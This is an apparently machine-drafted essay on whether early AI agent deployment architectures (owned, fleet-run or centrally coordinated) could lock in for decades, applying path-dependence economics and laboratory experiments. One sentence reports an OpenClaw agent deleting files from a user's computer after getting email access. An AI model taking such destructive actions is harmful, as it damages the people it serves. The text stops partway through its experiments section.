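# Could Early Deployment Architectures for AI Agents Lock In for Decades?

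## Three ways to deploy AI agents, and what lock-in means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as buying goods, writing software or driving a car, toward a goal someone has set. Its deployment architecture determines who runs the agent, who can change or stop it, and how it deals with other agents. There are three main possibilities. People can own and run the agents that serve them, a company can run agents in large numbers for its customers, or a common authority can direct the joint behaviour of many agents, whoever owns them. Companies and their customers are choosing among these now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for consumers since the middle of 2026 (Colville 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*). An early lead for one architecture might fade with the next generation of products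 or last for decades.

To see who controls an agent, we need to look at its parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is the large language model that does the planning. The harness is the program around it, which turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back for the next round, and can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold adds tools and extra modules such as a memory. Together, the harness and scaffold make up the running software. Two more things matter once the agent works for a particular person: the information it has stored about that person, and the credentials (passwords, card numbers, access keys) it uses to act in that person's name.

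### One household under each arrangement

Food shopping is a good test case. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes Pantry Brain, an agent that Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, is building because he kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten. It scans barcodes, tracks expiry dates and reminds him what to eat first. With a bank card and standing permission to reorder, such an agent would manage the household's purchases.

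Suppose the household owns the agent. Its software runs on a computer at home or on a server the family rents. The record of what the family eats is in a folder on the same machine, along with the shop logins and card details. In the purest case, the model is also a downloaded file on that machine. The family can rewrite the agent's instructions, copy the folder to another machine or shut the agent down without anyone's permission. But no operator is watching the agent, so if it orders far too much milk overnight, the family has to notice and fix the mistake themselves.

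In a fleet, one company runs the same kind of agent for millions of households. The company controls the model, the software, and the machines that store the agents' memory and credentials. A family can withdraw the card, close the account, or tell its agent to stop. But the company can also stop the agent, and it can change every household's agent overnight. It could use that power to fix the milk problem for everyone, or to make every agent prefer whichever supermarket pays the company a commission, a danger that Colville raises.

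Thousands of agents may try to book the same Saturday delivery slot. Services are already preparing for large numbers of agents that persistently try to get tickets or gear for their users, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). One solution could be for every agent to submit its order to a common scheduler, which decides who gets which slot and which orders share a van. These are centrally coordinated agents. They can differ in who holds the model, the software, the memory and the credentials, since one family may own its agent while the neighbours use a company's. The scheduler holds the register of admitted agents and the rules they must follow. It cannot switch off the computer in the cupboard, but it can remove that computer's agent from the register, which leaves the agent running but unable to get deliveries.

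The three labels thus mix two questions. Personal ownership and fleet operation concern who can change or stop an agent, while central coordination concerns who decides how agents act together. Reid and colleagues address the second question, sorting deployments by the minimum shared governance that interacting agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and each gives up control over the whole. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The scheme is designed for organisations and does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, but it shows that a household may fully control its own agent and still have no say over the environment in which that agent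 must work.

This is most likely to happen soon in payments. According to Forkast, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE are competing to become the standard for agents that handle money. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, opened a working group on agents in April 2026. If one such scheme becomes the standard, even an agent that a family owns outright will have to meet its requirements before a shop accepts the family's payment.

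### Personal in name, and personal in fact

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, shows how little we can conclude about an agent from the word "personal". Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person "stays in control of their Muse", and that control is real but limited. According to Meta, users choose which apps the agent can reach and how much it can do there. They can disconnect a service at any time, tell the agent to forget things, and read a log of everything it has done and plans to do. The agent asks them before it makes a purchase. It can also do household tasks, such as turning a recipe video from Instagram into a grocery list.

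Yet Muse runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, and on Meta's servers. Each user's data and credentials are stored there on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the others. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, calls this machine the "system of record" for whatever the user puts in, and adds that limited data leaves it for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is working). A separate program, the Sentinel, checks all the agent's traffic with the outside world, and the agent cannot override it. Meta's policies forbid looking inside users' machines, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told *Wired* that the company technically could (reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse*, 2026). Muse is therefore a fleet-operated agent with generous user controls.

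Meta has promised a version, due before the end of 2026, in which only the user holds the encryption key. This would be a substantial change because Meta could no longer read the memory. The key alone would not let the user move the agent to another company's servers or decline a new model.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent underneath Pantry Brain, comes much closer to personal ownership. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved to a foundation. Users run it on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server. It keeps its session records on that machine and its memories in plain text files, as Vultr's *How to deploy OpenClaw autonomous AI agent platform* explains. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released in October 2026, added full backups, so an owner should be able to move the agent to another machine.

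The model is the part of an agent that most often runs on a company's servers. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or the equivalent, at about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use without a hosted model. A single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory handles only lighter requests, and slowly. One of the sample set-ups sends requests first to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers and uses a local model as a backup, and the guide advises owners to keep hosted models available even when they run their own. These figures go out of date quickly. AMD's *Running OpenClaw Locally with Lemonade Server* describes a fully local set-up, and Meta has a model for local use, Muse Glimmer, which needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory according to The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026). Most office laptops still can't meet that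 requirement.

If the family's own agent calls a company's model, the company sees whatever text the agent sends, and it can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it. But the memory, credentials and software stay on the family's computer, and the owner can replace the model by editing a few lines in a settings file. The company therefore has much less control than Meta has over Muse. Running the model at home carries a different risk, because local models lack the safety filters that providers apply, as OpenClaw's developers warn. Owners who have the right to switch an agent off may also fail to do so in time. Axios reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she had given it access to her email.

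An organisation can also use the same code to run many agents. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a version with a control plane, which lets an organisation manage many long-running agents from one place. An agent that an employer runs this way belongs to the employer, even if the code is open.

Even advocates of personal agents expect some of the work to remain centralized. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that a platform that profits from its users' attention cannot also be their trusted agent, and they call for one that is "fully owned and controlled by the user". But their practical design divides the work between the user's device and the cloud. Ahn (2026), in *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC*, likewise expects companies to keep training the core models centrally while personal devices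 learn their owners' habits. Lock-in therefore need not affect a whole architecture at once. For example, families might be able to replace a model easily but have no way to escape the payment rules, or the reverse.

### What counts as lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Puffert, an economic historian, gives the example of railway gauge, the width between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways to the gauge of the coal tramways he already knew, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it.

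One common cause is increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. A shopping agent has increasing returns if its maker can learn from mistakes in the first million orders and prevent them for later customers. A network effect is an increasing return that arises because users benefit from others using the same or a compatible system. For example, neighbours whose agents share a protocol can pool their orders for a bulk discount, and each new neighbour makes the pool more valuable. When such returns are strong, small accidents at the start can decide which technology wins, as in a well-known model by the economist W. Brian Arthur.

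Switching costs are the money, time, data or learning that users lose when they change from one system to another. A family that leaves its agent after three years may have to teach the new one every allergy, preferred brand and delivery habit. Multihoming, the use of two or more competing systems at once, lowers these costs. A family that has two agents price the same shopping basket every week can drop either one without starting over.

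Lock-in is a state that persists because each party would lose more than it gained by leaving on its own, even if another state would serve them better. If every family in a town would prefer a new delivery scheduler, but the first to switch would get no deliveries, the old scheduler stays. The families might all gain if they switched together. Puffert notes that Arthur and Paul David, who developed the theory of path dependence, use "lock-in" to mean a stable equilibrium. Their critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis define it differently.

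Lock-in differs from mere durability because it can outlast the equipment that started it. A family might keep an old freezer because they have already paid for it, then buy another kind when it breaks down. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends with the equipment's service life. The railway gauge has outlasted all the original equipment built to it in the early nineteenth century, because new wheels had to fit the old track and new track had to fit the old wheels. Models and servers go out of date within a few years, so an agent architecture that lasted for decades would have to persist through something else, such as file formats, payment rules, contracts, laws or habits of trust.

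Popularity is also poor evidence of lock-in. Most families may choose fleet-operated agents because these work best, and if so, they will switch when something better appears. Until then, the number of users doesn't show whether families stay because they are satisfied or because they can't leave.

Monopoly, finally, depends on how many sellers there are. One firm might serve every household and keep them by good service alone, which would be monopoly without lock-in. A railway gauge locks in companies that compete with one another, and nobody owns it. Colville fears the combination, in which a few firms dominate and people can no longer change agents easily. But an architecture can lock in even when companies compete vigorously. A family might switch easily from Muse to Google's Spark, and then to a third company's agent, without leaving the fleet arrangement that all three share.

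### Decades, and the decisions that might last that long

The question here is whether early deployment architectures could last for decades, long enough to outlive several generations of models and hardware and probably some of the companies involved. Claims about lock-in often fail to distinguish this timescale from two others. One is a product cycle of a few years, such as the life of a phone or a corporate contract, and it is ordinary for a design to last that long. The other is indefinite lock-in, which no later generation of people could undo and which comes up mainly in arguments about far more advanced AI.

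Over a span that long, some early leads have faded and others have lasted. Ahn expects AI to follow the course of computing, which moved from mainframes, large central computers that users reached through terminals, to personal computers. Stephenson's railway gauge, however, kept its early lead. Neither precedent settles whether early architectures for agents will last.

The early decisions that might lock in an architecture fall into three groups: control, interoperability and oversight. Decisions about control determine who holds the model, software, memory and credentials, and who may change the agent or switch it off. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together. Decisions about it determine whether a shop admits any agent that meets a public standard or only its partners' agents. Portability is closely related and determines whether a family can take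 its purchase history along when it leaves a service. Oversight covers how people outside an agent can see what it does, trace who is responsible, and correct or stop it. It includes Muse's activity log and the filters that a model run at home lacks.

Consumer agents have been on the market for only months, so most of the evidence on whether their architectures could last for decades has to come from elsewhere. Economic models specify the conditions under which an early lead becomes difficult to reverse, and laboratory and natural experiments test whether people behave as the models assume. Historians and economists have disputed the long-run cases, including the typewriter keyboard, the videocassette, the railways and nuclear reactors. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because a similar vehicle can belong to its driver or to a fleet. The agents now in use show how hard it already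 is to switch, though only over a short period. The arguments about advanced AI depend on whether any of these precedents will still apply.

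## Economic models of how an early lead becomes hard to undo

If several firms' costs all fall as they grow, one firm will eventually take the whole market. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall recognized this, but could say only that the winner would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) went further, modelling customers who choose one after another to trace how a small early lead can grow until no rival can close it.

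### How chance picks a winner

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment fails, and each must choose immediately and keep what they chose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everybody gets more from a technology the more people have already adopted it. In the figures that Puffert adapts from Arthur, a person in the first group gets 10 + 0.1n from A and 8 + 0.1n from B, where n is the number of people who have already adopted the technology in question. A person in the second group gets 8 + 0.1n from A and 10 + 0.1n from B. We might think of A as a company's fleet agent and B as an agent the household owns, with one group caring more about convenience and the other about privacy.

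At first everyone follows their own taste. Suppose that m people have adopted A and n people have adopted B. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway if

8 + 0.1m > 10 + 0.1n,

which is the same as m − n > 20. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who like B better choose A. Each of them adds to A's lead, so nobody ever chooses B again. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. The threshold is just the strength of people's preference (2 units) divided by what each earlier adoption is worth (0.1 units). If each adoption were worth twice as much, a lead of 10 would be enough.

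Until one side reaches its threshold, A's lead rises by one whenever someone from the first group arrives and falls by one whenever someone from the second group does. Since the groups are equally large, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that derives the thresholds, treats them as "absorbing barriers", which the lead can reach but never leave. If customers keep arriving forever, the lead is certain to reach one of them. With Puffert's figures this takes a little over 400 arrivals on average. The wait grows with the square of the threshold, so a market in which people's tastes differ twice as much takes about four times as long to lock in. An early lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. By the usual formula for gambler's ruin (which the appendix prints with A and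 B exchanged), a technology that is 10 adoptions ahead wins about three times in four.

Arthur (1983), in *Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an observer who knows everybody's tastes and payoffs but not the order in which their old equipment will fail. Under increasing returns, this observer can be sure that one technology will take the market but can't predict which. Arthur's "small events" are whatever the observer doesn't know, so they need not be inherently random. If returns diminished instead, as they do for hydroelectric power once builders have used the best dam sites, people would drift back to whichever technology was behind, and the market would end up evenly split whatever the order of arrival. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with making economists' belief that markets choose the best technology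 a conditional one.

Two features of the model limit its use for predicting whether lock-in would last for decades. It counts adoptions rather than years, so the competition could take a month or a generation. The winner also keeps the market forever only because payoffs in the model never change and no third technology enters.

For a lead to lock in, returns must also keep growing until they outweigh differences in taste. Arthur noted that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can survive. If adoptions after the fifteenth added nothing in Puffert's example, A would never be worth more than 9.5 to people who prefer B, while B would always be worth at least 10 to them, so they would keep choosing B even if A were a thousand adoptions ahead.

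### How everyone can choose the worse technology

Neither technology in the race above is better overall, but in Arthur's second example everyone has the same tastes and one technology is better in the long run. Adopting A yields 10 + 0.1n and adopting B yields 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first newcomer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and by the time 100 people have adopted A, the choice is between 20 and 4. But B improves three times as fast with each adopter. If both had the same number of adopters, B would yield more once that number passed 30, and 100 people who all chose B would have received 1,885 units in total instead of 1,495. This happens even though each person took the better of the two options available to them. It also doesn't depend on chance, because the order of arrival makes no difference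 when everyone is alike.

Arthur acknowledged that his model makes three simplifying assumptions. People cannot wait for a technology to improve, because their old equipment has already failed. The benefit they get from a technology depends only on earlier adoptions, so they don't need to guess what others will do later. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can set its price or gain by promoting it.

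*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 reply to Arthur by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argues that his result depends mostly on these simplifications. If people knew the payoffs and could choose when to adopt, they would all want to go last, and neither technology would get started. In real markets somebody usually solves this problem, and Liebowitz and Margolis say that the same person will usually keep the market from settling on the inferior technology too. They compare A and B to two towns where firms do better if other firms have already settled there. Whoever owns the land in town B can offer the first firms cheap leases, or even pay them to come, because later arrivals will pay high rents. A technology can also have an owner, through a patent, a copyright or control of an essential part.

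In economics, a sponsor is a party that owns a technology and can profit from paying early adopters to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters to come, the owner of technology A could profitably spend up to 1,450 units on inducements and the owner of technology B up to 2,090. Applying their method for A to B gives 1,750 instead, but B's owner can still outbid A's.

### What it costs to start late

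How much a sponsor would have to spend depends on when it begins. The figures below illustrate this with Arthur's payoffs and are not estimates for any real market. They assume that B has a sponsor and A does not, that the sponsor knows all the payoffs, and that it can charge or pay each newcomer a different price. The sponsor pays early newcomers exactly what they lose by choosing B and charges later ones the full amount by which B is better. The figures also assume that people who already have A keep it and that borrowing is free.

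| | Nobody has adopted A | 100 people have adopted A |
|---|---|---|
| What A offers the next newcomer | 10 | 20 |
| Payment needed by the first adopter of B | 6 | 16 |
| Number of newcomers who need a payment | 20 | 54 |
| Total payments | 63 | about 435 |
| Adopters of B before the sponsor breaks even | 41 | 108 |
| Newcomers needed for B to yield more in total than A | more than 61 | more than 161 |

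At the start, the first newcomer loses 6 units by choosing B, the second loses 5.7, and so on until the twenty-first loses nothing. The losses add up to 63. After 100 adoptions of A, the first newcomer to B loses 16 units and the losses continue for 54 people, so the sponsor needs almost seven times as much money. It also has to cover all of the losses. If it runs out of funds after 40 newcomers, B offers 16 while A still offers 20, and everyone goes back to A. Arthur likewise concluded that when a government supports a technology that has fallen behind, a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one may drive the leading technology out altogether.

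The late entrant's task is easier if A has stopped improving. If A's returns had levelled off after 50 adoptions, A would offer newcomers 15 units instead of 20, and B's sponsor would have to pay about 207 units to win them over, rather than 435.

These numbers support Liebowitz and Margolis in one respect. A sponsor that can foresee B's value can rescue it even when it is far behind, provided enough newcomers are still to come. But the sponsor's interests can differ from the users'. In a market of 50 people, A would yield more in total than B, yet B's sponsor would make a profit of about 67 units by luring everyone to B, because A has no sponsor to bid against it. Sponsorship reliably favours the better technology only if both technologies have sponsors who can bid. Even then, an established sponsor may have other defences. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986)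 found that when a product becomes more valuable as more people use compatible products, a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

### Which bad outcomes could someone correct?

Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, early events have lasting effects but do no harm. If A and B are equally good, as in Arthur's first example, it doesn't much matter which wins.

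In the second degree, people later regret the path they took, but they could not have known better at the time. Suppose 100 people adopted A before anyone had discovered how fast B improves, and only 100 more people will ever need such a technology. B would have been the better choice at the outset, but it would now give the remaining newcomers less in total than A, so it makes sense to stay with A.

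Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure. In this case, people could correct the mistake, or could once have avoided it, at a cost lower than the benefit, but did not. Suppose 300 newcomers are on their way, and B would give them about 4,200 units more than A would, even starting from nothing. If somebody knows this and could arrange the change for less than that gain, but everyone still chooses A, the inefficiency is remediable. The test comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) explain in *Path Dependence* that it requires a critic of the market to point to a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering the remedy. They believe that remediable mistakes rarely last, because anyone who notices one can make money by correcting it, and they knew of no convincing example.

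Whether a bad outcome can be fixed therefore depends partly on how many people have yet to choose. A sponsor can recover much of its early spending if most customers are still to come, but the same technology may not be worth rescuing in a saturated market.

Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, thought third-degree path dependence barely made sense. If everyone involved would gain from a change even after paying all its costs, including the cost of negotiating it, rational people would already have made it. Critics who ask for a lasting example of such a state are therefore asking for something that can hardly exist. David uses "lock-in" to mean a stable state, good or bad, that only an outside shock can end. His example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the rules that governed American telephone service.

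David also objected that the test of remediability misses a loss. In the table above, a sponsor who starts late has to cover 435 units of users' losses. If B would bring in less than that, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that staying with A is efficient. David would ask why anyone let the amount rise from 63 to 435. He added that people usually patch a bad choice before it gets worse, as programmers did when they repaired old software before the year 2000, and that economists then count the repairs as productive work. Williamson had distinguished between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public action, and David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis had dropped the second kind.

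Puffert answers that a sponsor can only invest in B if it knows that B will be better, and with a new technology often nobody does. Both suppliers and users may think that A will continue to yield higher returns until it is too late to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this as second-degree path dependence and see no failure in it. That is fair, but people living with the result for thirty years may care more about the result than about whether anyone was to blame. This case is probably the more relevant one for early decisions about AI agents, since the people deciding can't yet know which arrangement will work best at scale.

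Puffert and David also point out that who gains matters as well as efficiency. If there are 100 newcomers and B's sponsor starts at once, B yields 1,885 units, 390 more than A would have. But if the sponsor charges all it can, users keep only 1,000 of those units, whereas an A that nobody owned would have given them 1,495. The more efficient technology then wins but leaves its users worse off. This is an extreme case, because competition between sponsors would leave users with more. Even so, none of the three degrees of path dependence would capture the users' loss.

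David recommended that governments keep options open for longer than impatient firms would like and spend the time learning more about them. This was the opposite of what his critics feared, which was that anyone who believed in path dependence would want officials to pick the winning technology. He accepted that people would have to do without the benefits of a settled choice in the meantime. How long to wait depends on how quickly useful information arrives.

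### Why users may not move together

Adopters in Arthur's model never have to persuade one another, but many real adopters do, because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. Puffert reports that David named three conditions in the 1980s for an early choice to persist in such cases.

Three conditions make an early lead hard to undo. The first is that the parts of a system depend on one another, so nobody can replace one part alone. The second is economies of scale in the use of a common technique, and the third is investment in equipment or skills that is hard to reverse. Railways meet all three conditions, and David thought typists and their keyboards did too. Hard-to-reverse investment makes switching expensive, and the other two conditions rule out the cheaper ways to switch, because a gradual change leaves the parts incompatible for a time and a sudden one requires many people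 to act at once.

Whether users of an old standard manage to switch together to a better one depends on what they know about each other. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an obsolete one. They showed that this can't happen if all firms have the same preferences and complete information. Suppose three families use an old delivery scheduler and would all prefer a new one if the others joined it. The third family will switch once the first two have. The second family knows this, so it will switch once the first has. The first family can predict both decisions, so it switches.

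The chain breaks if the families are unsure of one another, because each may wait for another to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia", and experimenters have since looked for it in the laboratory. Talking can help, and Farrell and Saloner also examined how much.

Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper adds that inertia is worse when the change has to be gradual, since those who move first bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. The opposite problem, which they call "excess momentum", can also occur. People may adopt a new standard so quickly that it strands those who still depend on the old one, even though the change does more harm than good overall. An early lead can therefore be lost, and switching to a new standard is not always an improvement.

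### What a company learns from its customers

People who expect AI companies to become entrenched often point to another mechanism, in which a popular product collects more data, the data improve the product, and the improvement attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled this loop and found that it differs from the older idea of learning by doing, in which a factory's costs fall with experience. Learning from data makes customers willing to pay more, rather than making the product cheaper to produce. It can also let a firm adapt the product to each individual and keep improving it while people are using it.

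In Arthur's model, early adopters are stuck with an early version, so they would gain by waiting if they could. Customers of a company that keeps updating its product, by contrast, benefit from whatever it learns later, so they have much less reason to wait.

The published version of the paper, Hagiu and Wright (2023), distinguishes two kinds of learning. In "across-user learning", a firm pools data from many customers to improve the product for all of them. In "within-user learning", the product improves for each customer as that customer uses it. Oxera's *Is knowledge power?*, by the same two economists, mentions driverless-car systems, which become more accurate with more driving, and smart thermostats, which adapt to their household.

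Only across-user learning lets existing customers make the product more valuable to the next one. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) makes across-user learning the condition for a "data network effect". Within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay but does nothing for a newcomer. Hagiu and Wright think people often confuse the two and then exaggerate how far data can lock in a market. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes Hagiu calling it "usually wrong" to think, as many executives do, that more customers bring more data until competitors drop out.

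How long a lead lasts depends largely on how much a product keeps improving as it gathers data. If a thermostat learns nearly all it needs in two weeks, a rival's can catch up just as fast. With self-driving cars, important rare cases keep turning up, so a firm with ten times the data may stay ahead for years. Customers' expectations also matter, because a firm that people expect to win will attract the customers who supply its data.

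Carolina Castaldi and Dosi observe in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty* that returns to knowledge often stop increasing but rarely start to decrease. When returns level off, a leader stops extending its lead but keeps the one it has, because a newcomer still has to build up the same knowledge before it can compete.

### What the models imply for AI agents

Arthur, David and their critics wrote about keyboards, video recorders and power stations, so applying their work to AI agents is an inference. That inference depends on which returns grow with adoption under each architecture, who would pay to get the architecture started, and where the returns level off.

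A company that operates a fleet of agents is the clearest case of across-user learning, because it can apply what one family's agent learns to all the others at almost no cost. The company is also a natural sponsor, since it can give its agent away for years if it expects to earn money from subscriptions or commissions later. For routine shopping, the learning probably levels off soon, because most families buy much the same things from the same few shops. The company should keep learning from unusual tasks for longer. Some returns may fall as the fleet grows, because its agents compete for the same Saturday delivery slots.

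Two things weaken the case that this learning would lock in fleets in general. It favours one company over another, but families can change companies and still use a fleet. People who own their agents can also get some of the learning. OpenClaw users who call a hosted model benefit from whatever its maker has learned from everyone else, though they don't get the record of how millions of agents dealt with particular shops unless they find a way to pool their own records.

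The asset that grows most obviously in a personally owned agent is its memory, which is within-user learning. Three years of a family's shopping records are just as useful to that family if no other family owns such an agent. The memory creates a switching cost, which is low if the records are plain text files that another program can read. Adoption brings some increasing returns, since more users will report faults and write extensions, and everybody can install the results. But a sponsor is harder to find. A foundation that gives away its code can't subsidise early users and raise the price later, because anyone may copy the code and offer it for nothing. Liebowitz and Margolis would suggest looking for the owner of some essential input, which here could be a company that makes the chips or computers on which people run their agents. Without such a company, personal ownership might be like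 the better technology in Arthur's second example, with nobody to pay the first 63 units.

Some families will care more about privacy or control than about anything a fleet can learn from its other customers. If the fleet's returns from adding customers level off before they outweigh that preference, those families will keep choosing their own agents however popular fleets become. The same happens in Arthur's first example, where people who prefer B keep choosing it if adoptions stop adding value early. But if a fleet's agents become so much more capable that even private people switch, the market will lock in to fleets, which is the usual outcome in that example. The model alone can't determine which of these will happen. That depends on how strongly families prefer privacy or control and on when the fleets' returns level off, so those are the quantities to measure.

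Central coordination fits the models of persistence best. Each shop that accepts a payment scheme makes it more useful to every agent, and each agent that joins makes it more useful to shops. Because the benefits also depend on who joins later, people will try to guess which scheme others expect to win. Arthur thought that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even if they have very little basis. David's three conditions would also all apply. Checkouts, banks and agents have to use the same rules, the scheme works better at scale, and shops will have paid to connect their systems and train their staff. The card companies promoting rival schemes are well-funded sponsors, while an industry body such as the FIDO Alliance has less to gain from any one outcome.

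The returns here level off once nearly every shop has joined, but that does little to help a rival scheme. The rival starts with no shops, and neither shops nor agents want to join first. So the models give more reason to expect shared rules and registries to last a long time than to expect any company's fleet of agents to do so.

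## Laboratory and natural experiments on lock-in

In theory, people may stay with an inferior technology even if they would all gain from leaving it, because nobody wants to go first. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to reproduce this in the laboratory, but their subjects left the inferior technology every time.

### Sixty markets that escaped

Hossain and Morgan put people in groups of four, two of one type and two of another, like two buyers and two sellers choosing between two marketplaces. Each person earned more on a platform that had more people of the opposite type and fewer of their own. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs. In one version, each person earned 9 points a round after fees if all four chose platform A and 7 if all four chose platform B. But anyone who switched from B to A while the others stayed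 on B dropped from 7 points to 1.

Hossain and Morgan ran 60 experimental markets of 15 rounds each. For the first five rounds only one platform was open, usually the inferior one. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 people took part and that every market settled on a single platform, never the inferior one. Even when the better platform charged the higher fee, it had 90% of the users after four rounds. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* concluded that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

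Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, using the original software. With the original payoffs they got the same result, and the better platform held more than 80% of the market after the eighth round. They then changed one payoff, raising it from 13 points to 24 before fees. It went to anyone on the inferior platform who had both people of the opposite type there and no rival of their own type.

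The change, to what game theorists call a payoff off the equilibrium path, should have made no difference to a rational player. Staying put was already the best choice in that situation, and the situation could not last, because the absent rival was earning 1 point alone and would do better to come back. Yet coordination collapsed, and in the version described above, the better platform's share stayed below 30% for the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland found that the standard theories of how people choose between equilibria couldn't explain this, but that a simple kind of learning could. People repeat choices that have earned them high payoffs, so a seller who once had both buyers to itself keeps making the same choice.

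These groups were not locked in either, because they never settled on the inferior platform. In the final market, 27% of players changed platform from one round to the next with the raised payoff, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. But after the inferior platform had a head start as a monopoly, people were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform under the raised payoffs. The estimate under the original payoffs was 9 points, but less certain.

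Hossain and Morgan's result therefore doesn't show that markets in general escape inferior platforms. It holds when an occasional success on the inferior platform earns little. Heggedal and Helland interpret the raised payoff as a high profit that someone makes when competitors are absent, and early markets for agents may well offer such profits. For example, the only supermarket on a payment scheme would get all the agents' business for a while.

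Bozzo (2009) had already objected that Hossain and Morgan's payoffs leave out learning by using and the growth of complementary products. He thought payoffs more like Arthur's could easily produce lock-in. He was right about the design, because five rounds of monopoly produced no trained staff, stored data or accessories, and the better platform was worth as much in round six as it would have been in round one. The experiment tested whether expectations alone can keep four people on a worse platform. A company with a five-year lead in agents would also benefit from trained staff, stored data and complementary products.

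### Who goes first

Farrell and Saloner expected people to have trouble coordinating a switch when they don't know one another's preferences. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) tested this in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, using 1,913 two-person games. Each player drew a private number between 0 and 10 that measured how much they would like a new platform. If both stayed on the old platform, they earned 7 each. If both switched, each earned their own number plus 2, so anyone with a number above 5 preferred switching together to staying together. A player who stayed behind alone earned 5. A player who switched alone earned their number, or half of it in a harsher version of the game. Players could switch immediately or wait to see what the other did and then decide, but they could not switch back.

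According to the theory, players in the milder version should lead if their number is above 6, wait and follow a leader if it is between 3 and 6, and otherwise never move. In the harsher version, only players with numbers above 7.3 should lead. Two players are stuck when both would like to move but neither has a number high enough to go first. Since every number was equally likely, this should happen to 4% of pairs in which both players prefer the new platform in the milder version, and 21% in the harsher one.

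When their partner led, players in the middle range followed 90% of the time in the milder version and 87% in the harsher one. When their partner didn't lead, they stayed put more than 90% of the time. Players were more hesitant to lead. Those with high numbers went first 92% of the time if switching would pay whatever their partner did, but only 71% of the time if they could end up worse off by switching alone. As a result, players got stuck somewhat more often than theory predicts.

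Letting players first announce which platform they meant to choose improved coordination considerably, though the evidence comes from one session with 20 people. Heggedal and colleagues also concluded that insuring leaders against failure, or subsidising a joint move, would reduce overall efficiency. For agents, this suggests that multihoming could matter a lot. A family risks little by being first to try a new delivery scheduler if it can keep the old one, but otherwise it faces the risks of the harsher game. Agents might also poll one another about their owners' preferences with almost no effort, which human customers can't easily do.

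Switching costs may be less of an obstacle than they seem if people know that their current arrangement isn't working. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey gave each of two players a pair of platforms. Each platform worked with only one of the other player's, and neither player knew which. If the players started mismatched, exactly one of them had to switch, because they would be mismatched again if both did. Each preferred the other to pay for the switch. They couldn't talk, but each could choose a probability of switching. A match was worth an average of 70 extra points a round, and each switch cost 0, 10 or 30 points.

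When a match always paid off, players who knew they were mismatched chose switching probabilities close to those predicted by Ballard and Boosey's formula, which gives 50% when switching is free, 46% at a cost of 10 and 40% at a cost of 30. Over that range, the chance that exactly one player switches, which ends the mismatch, falls only from 50% to 48% a round. A cost equal to more than 40% of a round's gain therefore barely delayed a match.

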